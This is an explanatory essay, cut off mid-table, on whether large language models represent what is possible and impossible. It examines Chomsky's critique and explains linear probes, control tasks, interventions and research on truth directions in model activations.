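# Do large language models represent what is possible and impossible?

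## What does the claim say, and which parts of it can be tested?

Large language models are programs that predict text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one, and its fluency revived an old dispute over whether statistics about words can amount to knowledge of a language or of the world it describes. In a much-quoted opinion essay for the New York Times, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Noam Chomsky, a linguist, has argued since the 1950s that children are born with mental machinery specific to language. Ian Roberts is also a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull directed artificial intelligence at a technology company.

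The claim still has defenders. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) repeats it for languages in particular and draws the same contrast with the human brain. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "distinguishing" means, and the possible meanings are hard to tell apart without some idea of what goes on inside a language model.

### What a language model computes

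In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. In their illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the model draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs again. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the German word *Trägheit* (inertia) is three tokens.

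Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives its string probability. For the continuation "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Whole sentences have minute probabilities, so researchers usually work with the negative logarithm, called surprisal. For a single word it is

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

and surprisals add up where probabilities multiply. The two words above come to 1.18 + 0.38 = 1.56 bits.

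Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence as a message that somebody puts into words, with or without an error. On this account, a string may have a low probability because its wording breaks a rule of the language, as in "a glass of water cold", or because hardly anyone would want to express the message, as in "a glass of cold tears". Both examples come from Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*.

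A neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, computes the probabilities from the input. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, and the network computes the next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the top layer. A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions, where words of similar meaning tend to lie close together. In Jurafsky and Martin's map, "sweet" is near "honey" and "candy" and far from "fried".

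Once a model is trained, its weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while its hidden states change. The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. They start out random. During training, a program feeds in real text, compares each of the model's predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. After this stage, developers usually train a model further on instructions, human preferences between answers, and reasoning problems with checkable solutions.

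### The argument of the essay

Chomsky and colleagues distinguish explanation from description and prediction, using the example of someone letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" describes what happened, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" would have predicted it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen without gravity. These are statements about what could and could not happen, and Chomsky and colleagues consider the ability to make them the mark of intelligence. They argue that machine learning consists of description and prediction, and "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

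They argue that such programs are incapable of more because their design sets no limit on what the programs can learn, or rather memorize. Humans, they say, have a universal grammar, an inborn set of constraints on the languages a child can acquire, whereas the programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They also say that humans are limited in the explanations they can rationally conjecture, while a machine learning system can learn "both that the earth is flat and that the earth is round".

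Chomsky had made the same point a year earlier in a private email about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, published the email in May 2022 in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*. In it, Chomsky compares the model to a two-word theory that somebody brings to a physics conference: "Anything goes." The theory accommodates all the laws of nature, including the unknown ones, but it also accommodates everything impossible, so it explains nothing.

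Put as an argument, this comes to:

1. A learner that will fit any pattern in its data draws no line between possible patterns and impossible ones.
2. Language models are learners of that kind.
3. Therefore, language models draw no line between the possible and the impossible.

Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, instead reconstruct the argument around what is innate. In their version, the human brain has a natural structure for language and language models have none, so no amount of learning will give them true intelligence. They object that this last step is unfalsifiable, which seems right. The version above has the advantage that premise 2 concerns something people can measure.

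The argument is invalid because "language model" means one thing in premise 2 and another in the conclusion. If anything can fit any pattern, it is an untrained network together with a training procedure. The conclusion is about the trained network, whose weights were set by trillions of tokens of human writing. Getting from one to the other requires a further premise, which Chomsky and colleagues do not supply.

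### Learning, encoding and use

The sentence about the possible and the impossible therefore combines at least three claims. The first, about learning, is that a network in training picks up every pattern with equal ease, whether or not the pattern is possible. The second, about encoding, is that nothing in a trained model's hidden states distinguishes the possible from the impossible. The third, about use, is that a trained model cannot reason with such a distinction, for instance to work out what a dropped apple would do without gravity.

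The learning claim does not entail the encoding claim, because the learning claim compares what the same training procedure produces from different texts, while the encoding claim concerns one model trained on the text that developers really used. Suppose engineers train two copies of the same network, one on books that all describe a flat earth and one on ordinary text, and both copies fit their text equally well, as the learning claim predicts. This result would not show whether the copy trained on ordinary text is neutral on the shape of the earth. Ordinary text contains time zones, shipping routes, satellite orbits and quiz answers, as well as flat-earth forums and the many people who reply to them. A network that predicts all this well may have come to encode "the earth is flat" as false, even though different training text would have led to a different result.

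Chomsky's own theory of how children learn language provides a parallel. An infant can learn English or Spanish with equal ease, depending on which one it hears. Yet an adult who grew up with English notices at once that "a glass of water cold" is wrong. The infant's ability to learn either language does not imply that the adult cannot tell grammatical from ungrammatical English.

If anything, the learning claim helps the other side, because a network that will fit any pattern will also fit whatever pattern in human writing separates the possible from the impossible, provided the writing contains one. But the network has to predict the flat-earther's sentences as well as the geographer's, and it might do this by tracking who tends to write what, without encoding anything that corresponds to truth or possibility. So the argument from learning doesn't settle the encoding claim.

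A defender can reply that any distinction a trained model makes between the possible and the impossible came from its training text, and that different text would have changed it. This is true, and it bears on the question Chomsky has worked on for most of his career, why human languages are as they are. But it does not make the trained model incapable of drawing the distinction. Leivada and colleagues think the essay's claim is "both on the right track and in need of reconsideration". If the claim is that models would learn to use impossible concepts after training on them, they call it true but trivial, since people can also invent and learn a word for any impossible concept. If "impossible" means a pattern that never occurs in the training text, they think the claim goes too far, because models give low probabilities to phrases like "a glass of cold laptops". They caution, however, that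 the low probability may reflect only a poor match with familiar wording, in which case the model has detected that the phrase is odd but not why.

The learning claim is also ambiguous, because "unlimited in what they can learn" is about which patterns a model can learn at all, while "with equal facility" is about how easily it learns them. A learner may be able to learn every pattern and still need ten times as much data for some as for others. Researchers call such a preference among generalisations that fit the same data an inductive bias. Premise 1 is plausible only if it is about ease, since a learner that learns some patterns late and badly does distinguish them from the rest, if only weakly. Ease is also the part of the claim most open to experimental testing. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) found that small models learned ordinary English more readily than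 scrambled versions of it, though linguists dispute what follows from this result.

If the use claim is true, the encoding claim is true too, because a model that reliably gave right answers to new questions about what could happen would have to differ somewhere inside between the possible cases and the impossible ones. Showing that the use claim is false would leave the encoding claim standing, because a difference in a model's hidden states might have no effect on anything the model writes.

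### An early reply and an early defence

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave to work at OpenAI, answered the essay within days in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. Chomsky and colleagues had complained that a model could learn false facts or grammars from false data, and Aaronson replied, "how could it be otherwise?" They had also suggested that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anybody, when it means that there is no reasoning with him. Aaronson typed the sentence into ChatGPT and reported that it seemed to handle it correctly.

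The rhetorical question is a good one about facts, because anything that learns the shape of the earth from testimony, including a person, can learn it wrongly from bad testimony. It has less force for grammar, because Chomsky can answer that no amount of data would lead a child to acquire certain grammars in the normal way.

In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Marcus defended the essay. He thought it was overwritten, leaned on anecdotes and had little contact with the empirical literature, but he held that its overall point was correct and that language models do not reliably understand the world. His argument about method is more useful. A stopped clock is right twice a day and has no working representation of time, so a correct output by itself is poor evidence of what is inside. That counts against Aaronson's single trial and equally against the essay, which contains a guess about what a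 program might do with the sentence about John but reports no test of it.

Chomsky wrote to Marcus as soon as the defence appeared. He said the flaw was "a matter of principle, irremediable", and that better performance on language would only make it plainer, since the same models would improve on impossible systems too. His prediction that better models will also improve on impossible systems could turn out false, although his claim as a whole can be read as untestable.

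### Three kinds of impossibility

Like "distinguish", "impossible" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot or could not be, each true for a different reason. For example, a chess player cannot castle while in check because the rules forbid it, and no one can fly from London to New York in under an hour because no plane that fast has been built. Three kinds of impossibility matter for the dispute about language models.

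Something is logically impossible if it conflicts with the laws of logic. The standard example is a married bachelor. "Bachelor" means "unmarried man", so the description contradicts itself, whatever the facts about the world are.

Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with the laws of nature. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, although a story where something does involves no contradiction. Many philosophers think the laws themselves could have been different. A counterfactual is a situation in which some fact or law is stipulated to differ from the real one, such as the apple without gravity.

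Linguistic impossibility is a stranger notion because it is relative to a learner. *Mission* includes an invented variety of English in which the marker that shows whether a verb is singular comes four words after the verb, roughly as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". The rule is simple to state and easy to program, but no known human language seems to have one like it. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) quotes the linguist Andrea Moro, who defines an impossible language as one in which a word's position in the sequence can rigidly determine its dependencies on other words. Chomsky allows that people might master such a system as a puzzle, but he denies that a child could acquire it as a language. Kallini and colleagues point out that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language. An impossible language is also different from a mistake in a possible one. "Water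 cold" is bad English, but Spanish regularly puts the adjective after the noun.

A grammatical sentence can describe something logically and physically impossible, as in "The married bachelor outran a beam of light", while an ungrammatical one can describe a household chore, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". A model could therefore be sensitive to one kind of impossibility but not to others. The essay moves between kinds without notice. Its apple example concerns physical law, its universal grammar example concerns language, and its flat earth example is primarily a false claim. Napoleon's victory at Waterloo is also false, but it could have happened. A model that encoded the flat earth and Napoleon's victory only as false would distinguish true statements from untrue ones, but not possible ones from impossible ones.

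Chomsky and colleagues call successful prediction without explanation "pseudoscience", a judgement about what science should aim at that no experiment could settle. The three claims, about learning, encoding and use, are easier to test. For learning, researchers can train fresh copies of a network on English and on doctored English and compare how quickly the errors fall. For encoding, they can collect hidden states for sentences about possible and impossible events, train a simple classifier called a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart, and then alter the hidden states to see whether the output changes as predicted. For use, they can tell the model that a familiar law fails and ask what happens next, preferably in cases that nobody has written about before.

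## How can researchers tell whether a model represents something?

A correct answer is poor evidence of what is inside a model, as Marcus's stopped clock illustrated, and a wrong answer is not much better. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a driver, Maha, who has to pick up her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may succeed without a map because her habit of turning right happens to take her there, or fail with a good map because of roadworks, so somebody would have to look in the car to find out whether she has one.

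Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that some critics confuse a system's goal with its means when they say a language model has no representations to find because it only predicts sequences. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet people track the truth about some things as a by-product. A language model might also track the truth about some things as a by-product of predicting text.

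Looking is easy in one respect. Researchers can record every number that an openly published network computes for a sentence, change any of them and run the network again. The hard part is knowing what the numbers mean. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small relative of the 405-billion-weight model, each token has 4,096 of them at each of 32 layers, and none comes with a label. The standard tool is the linear probe. (The inductive bias probe, despite its name, is a different kind of test, which examines how a model generalises from new data.)

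### A probe, step by step

Probing starts with sentences whose labels researchers already know. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They ran each statement through a model and saved the hidden state of the final token, the full stop, at one layer, because only that token's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence. They then trained a classifier to predict the labels from some of these hidden states and tested it on the rest. The classifier's only input was the hidden states, and training it did not change the model's weights. They repeated this at every layer because a property may be easy to extract at one layer but not at another.

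Their classifier was a logistic probe. In its general form,

P(label = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. (Poulis and colleagues left out b and subtracted the average hidden state beforehand, which serves much the same purpose.) w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a sentence's hidden state lies. When the labels are "true" and "false", w is a truth direction.

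A cruder method needs only averages. If μ₁ is the mean hidden state of the sentences with one label and μ₀ the mean for the other, the difference-of-means direction is

d = μ₁ − μ₀,

and a new sentence gets the score

score(h) = d · (h − m), where m = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2.

The point m lies halfway between the two means, so a positive score puts the sentence on the first side and a negative score on the second.

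In an invented example, a hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096. Three sentences about possible events lie at (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), and three about impossible events lie at (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so d = (3, −1) and m = (2.5, 2.5). The score for a sentence at (x, y) is 3x − y − 5. A new sentence at (3, 2) scores 9 − 2 − 5 = 2, which is positive, so the method classifies it as possible. A logistic probe trained on the same six sentences might have w = (2, −1) and b = −3. Its score for the new sentence is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so it gives a 73% probability that the event is possible.

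Researchers often summarise a probe's performance on held-out sentences by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three held-out possible sentences score 4, 2 and −1, and three impossible ones score 1, −3 and −7. The possible sentence scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies only four of the six sentences correctly. Adding 10 to every score would make it classify every sentence as possible, but the AUROC would stay at 0.89 because it depends only on the ranking. Guessing gives 0.5. If every score changed sign, the AUROC would fall to 0.11, and the probe would still separate the two groups quite well but would tend to score the impossible sentences higher.

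### How a probe can mislead

A high AUROC shows that something in the hidden states correlates with the labels, but it may be something trivial. If the sentences about impossible events are longer, or contain "square" and "circle" more often, a probe can succeed by detecting length or vocabulary.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, built 85 prompts from 17 philosophical cases and ran them through Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Each case had five prompts, consisting of an incoherent statement, such as one describing a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, three rewordings of it, and a coherent control, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle". Lee put all five prompts from a case in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a probe could have learned the square circle from one wording and recognised it in another. Lee also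 reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes. Four-fifths of the prompts were incoherent, so a probe that always answered "incoherent" would have been right 80% of the time but had a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18. A classifier given only the number of tokens reached 0.54. Two others used word or character frequencies, with less weight on strings common to many of the prompts, and reached at most 0.52. Lee then repeated the test with the labels shuffled within each family 1,999 times. The probability that chance alone would do as well as the real labels was 0.0005, or 0.0175 after correcting for the 35 depths tried. So the probe probably did not rely on word counts. However, Lee points out that all the coherent sentences, and none of the incoherent ones, were written as controls, so a subtler difference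 in how the two kinds were written could have helped the probe.

Held-out families still share whatever features are common to the whole dataset, so researchers also test a probe on a different dataset without retraining it. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would produce these results. It would give a high score to the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France", but tests on plain statements could not expose this error because the probe would get those right.

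Yetman is not very worried about probes that detect a correlate of truth. Nerve cells in the visual cortex respond to patterns of light on the retina, and the brain still uses their activity as information about objects. Similarly, a correlate of truth carries information about truth. That is correct, but a probe that picked up odd wording would not help settle whether a model distinguishes impossible events from odd wording, which is the question in dispute here.

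Another danger is that the probe learns the task by itself. A hidden state usually preserves enough about its token for a powerful classifier to identify the word, and the classifier can then memorise the right label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 labels and kept it wherever it occurred. ELMo can't encode these random pairings, so a probe that does well on the control task has memorised them.

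| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could learn almost anything, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the conclusion about where a model encodes something. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make words easier to tell apart.

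*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probing needs a baseline but objects to control tasks that give each word a fixed random label, because the resulting task is unlike any in language. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Everything the probe has to memorise increases this number, however accurate the probe eventually becomes.

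A control has to match the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when researchers transplant them. Hidden states from early in the reasoning do this more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among hidden states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

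High selectivity means that a probe does well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for its success. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. This goes too far, because a probe that reads off sentence length will also be selective if length correlates with the real labels. An experiment therefore needs both control tasks, to test for memorisation, and word-count baselines, to test for surface cues such as length.

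### Changing the hidden state

Even a probe that passes all these tests may have found information that the model never uses. Yetman compares this to a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the printing works. A driver uses only the information about the streets. To test whether the model uses the information a probe has found, researchers change the hidden state, let the remaining layers run and see whether the output changes as predicted.

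The simplest intervention, steering, adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength and the sign. In the two-dimensional example, the new sentence lay at (3, 2) with a score of 2. With α = −1 it moves to (0, 3) and its score drops to −8, well into impossible territory. If the model had been about to answer that the event could happen, and now answers that it could not, the later layers evidently respond to that direction.

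Researchers can also remove the information instead of reversing it. Moving the same sentence back along d to (2.4, 2.2) brings its score to exactly zero, so the difference-of-means method can no longer classify it. But the later layers might be using some other direction. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore requires a removal to make every successful and plausible probe less certain, since nobody knows which of them comes closest to what the later layers do. The invented logistic probe only just meets this requirement, as its probability goes from 0.73 to 0.40, which is closer to 0.5.

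Harding also requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same results before and after the change. A hidden state carries information about many things, so a change meant to affect one of them can easily damage another. Researchers can estimate how much disturbance to expect by making random changes of the same size.

The output also has to change in a way that fits the information removed. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" by assigning 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". Suppose researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model then assigns 50% to each verb, that is good evidence that it was using the information. If it instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the output has changed, but the model still favors the correct singular verb.

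Disabling one part of a model may have no effect because another part can produce the same output. Similarly, if burning grease and lightning set fire to a house at the same moment, the house would have burned down even without the lightning. Yetman points out that researchers can run a language model again on the same input and disable each suspected cause in turn, which they can't do with a house fire.

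Positive results also support only limited claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about the inside of models into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. In their example, a probe that predicts a model's refusals of harmful requests from its hidden states shows an association. On their view, this does not yet justify saying that the model represents refusal there. An intervention that produces refusals shows that changing this hidden state changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that researchers have found the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. The third level concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if one hidden state had been different. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. For example, Joshi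 and colleagues mention cases where a direction taken from an accurate probe did not reliably steer the model.

By late 2026, tools for reading the most advanced models had moved well beyond simple probes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In December, however, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how such networks work, towards monitoring and other safety work with earlier benefits.

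### What else a representation needs

Machine learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation, and in that sense models trivially have representations. Philosophers use the word more strictly. Harding proposes three criteria: the hidden states carry information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a hidden state can be wrong about the property.

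The last of these helps explain a model's mistakes. Suppose that BERT, another early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the hidden state until probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the suspicion was right, and there was a specific error to correct.

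Yetman drops the criterion because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A map of Toronto on which only the motorways are correct will serve a driver who never leaves them, and a perfect map held upside down will reliably get a driver lost. Yetman instead requires information that the system can exploit, that enables robust behaviour across many tasks, and that helps cause that behaviour. This may well be a better definition, but error is too useful as a test to give up, because it separates what a model encodes from the labels that researchers supply. If a hidden state lies on the wrong side of the probe's boundary and the model then gives the matching wrong answer, the probe has found something closer to the model's own classification. There is a hint of this in Lee's data, where a probe trained to predict Gemma's eventual answer reached a balanced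 accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the correct labels. But Gemma classified only 12 of the 85 prompts as coherent, so the 0.92 is uncertain, and Lee did not intervene on the hidden states.

Herrmann and Levinstein set standards for a more specific kind of representation, one that works like a belief. It should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model, and each of these is a matter of degree. Coherence requires that a model that encodes a statement as true also encode its negation as false. The same idea extends to possibility. A model that encodes an event as impossible should also encode "this event and a light shower" as impossible, and it should never encode an event as both actual and impossible. A representation is not uniform if one direction marks truths about cities and an unrelated one marks truths about arithmetic.

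For the experiments on truth and possibility, these demands come down to three grades of evidence.

1. The property is decodable. A simple probe separates the two classes on held-out families of sentences. It clearly beats baselines that see only length and word frequencies, and it does badly on random labels.
2. The code is general. The same probe works without retraining on new subjects and new sentence forms, negation included, and its verdicts are reasonably coherent.
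3. The model causally uses it. Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction changes the output as predicted. Random changes of the same size do not have this effect, and unrelated abilities survive.

A model can meet a later grade without meeting an earlier one. A direction might steer a model's answers about cities but not about animals, in which case the model uses something narrower than truth. "The model represents impossibility" is a fair description only when a code is both general and causally used. Failing the first grade is weaker evidence than passing it, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Meeting the third grade does not establish the use claim, since a hidden state can change a model's answer from "yes" to "no" without enabling it to work out what a dropped apple would do if there were no gravity.

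## Do language models represent whether a statement is true?

Researchers have looked for representations of truth in language models for longer than they have looked for representations of possibility. The results on truth also matter for possibility, because every impossible statement is false, so a probe that seems to detect impossibility may only be detecting falsehood. There is good evidence that simple probes can read whether a statement is true from a model's activations, and fairly good evidence that one direction in those activations often works across subjects and sentence forms. It is much less clear that models use that direction.

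### The trouble with "not"

Three early methods date from 2022 and 2023. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels. They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a direction along which the two have opposite values, since exactly one of them is true. This search could instead find what most people believe, which also tends to flip when a statement is negated. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the difference-of-means method. They concluded, partly from interventions, that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction.

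In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried the first two methods on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For instance, Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did badly on negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. On their account, a statement's hidden state is roughly

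h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. t_G and t_P are directions, and t_P depends on both truth and negation.

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Germany | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Germany | +1 | −1 | −1 |
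| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France. So for statements about cities, t_P marks whether the named city is in the named country, and t_G marks whether the sentence is true.

The formula shows why probes fail on negation. Among affirmative statements, the mean for true ones and the mean for false ones differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements the means differ by 2(t_G − t_P). How well the probe separates true negations from false ones therefore depends on

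(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe tends to score false negations above true ones. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance on negations, and if t_G is longer, it tends to score true negations higher. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets researchers isolate t_G. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in several models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and used it to build a classifier that classified 94% of simple statements correctly.

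Which direction is longer depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. This pattern fits the reversed scores on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. It also fits the finding that, in the middle layers, probes trained only on plain statements about cities classified the negated ones well. The two dimensions therefore seem to be a stage in the model's processing, with early layers encoding that Paris goes with France and later layers adding the effect of "not".

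Other researchers have since used Bürger's method on a newer model, Qwen3-32B. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a general truth direction fitted on statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, together with their negations. The direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 when tested without refitting on 200 other statements in 15 versions of the model. But at a threshold that let through 1% of false statements, it caught a median of only 50% of the true ones.

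*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that in small models, a single direction also fell further short of a full linear probe as the share of facts the model could not produce rose.

### Truth that a model encodes but does not use

A model can encode the truth of a negated statement and still answer wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probe results with the models' own answers in six open models. Each had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further as an assistant. In every model, probes identified the truth of statements with and without "not" with perfect or near-perfect scores. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

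To locate the repair, Laubrock swapped hidden states between versions of a model at chosen positions in the prompt. By the middle layers, the repair was transferred by swaps at the positions after the statement, which contain the question and the cue to answer. In earlier layers, the hidden states of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested this way. So post-training mainly changed how the model read out information it already had.

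In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly found that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B often answer questions involving negation wrongly even though they have two mechanisms that handle it correctly. One suppresses concepts related to the word after "not". The other, which matters more, builds a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" makes "liquid" and "solid" more likely. The models still gave wrong answers because parts of the late-layer attention promoted simple shortcuts. When the researchers disabled those parts, accuracy on these questions rose considerably.

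From outside, a base model that gets "Paris is not in Germany" wrong would look as if it could not tell true from false.

### Facts a model recalls and facts it must work out

A model can recall that Paris is in France, but it probably has to work out whether (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. Poulis and colleagues compared the two cases by giving the same models tasks of increasing difficulty. The easier factual tasks used single statements about cities, negations, and pairs of statements joined by "and". The harder ones required counting, such as judging whether exactly two cities on a list of five are in Germany. The arithmetic tasks had one, two or three operations.

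For recalled facts, probes were almost perfect from the early to middle layers on. For arithmetic and for counting over long lists, they worked only in later layers and were less accurate. A probe trained and tested on lists of five cities reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two reached only 0.57 on lists of five. Most of the drop came between two cities and three, probably because the model can handle a list of two without counting, by checking that both cities are in the country, as it would for two statements joined by "and".

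Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes trained on one-operation sums did well on other one-operation sums, but much worse on sums with two operations and worse again on sums with three. Training on two operations did not help much, and the AUROC on three was below 0.65. But a probe trained on one-operation sums transferred well to recalled facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. The representation of correctness in easy sums therefore seems to extend to facts about cities but not to harder sums.

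It is unclear how much of this is about truth. Poulis and colleagues did not check the models' answers, so on the hardest sums the models may not have worked out the result by the full stop, in which case there was nothing about the statement's truth for a probe to detect. Harder statements were also longer. The four models had between 2 and 9 billion weights, and probes may fail at a different point in much larger models, or in models that write out their reasoning first.

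Models evidently also encode a statement's truth somewhat differently when they have to judge the statement than when they only read it. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes. In many layers, the new truth directions for recalled facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones. But with such instructions, probes trained on one-operation sums transferred perfectly to recalled facts.

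### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a base model learns to mark statements as true or false, though nobody trains it to do so, because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. An encyclopedia that is right about the capital of France, for example, is likely to be right about the country's rivers. A model that can detect whether a text has been accurate so far can therefore predict the next fact with more or less confidence.

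They tested this by training networks on artificial text with that property. Nothing in the design referred to truth. The networks first learned to look up facts. Training then separated the hidden states for true and false contexts along a line, and the networks used the difference to adjust their confidence in the next answer.

On Ravfogel and colleagues' account, a network that tracks which writers are reliable has to compare what they write with facts it has stored, and that comparison encodes truth, at least for well-known facts. This eases the worry that a network might predict what flat-earthers and geographers write by tracking who writes what instead of tracking truth. But a code for truth that arises this way may behave oddly when the context calls for false statements, for example when somebody asks the model to lie.

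### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction covers five kinds of truth, the broadest such test.

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
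| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
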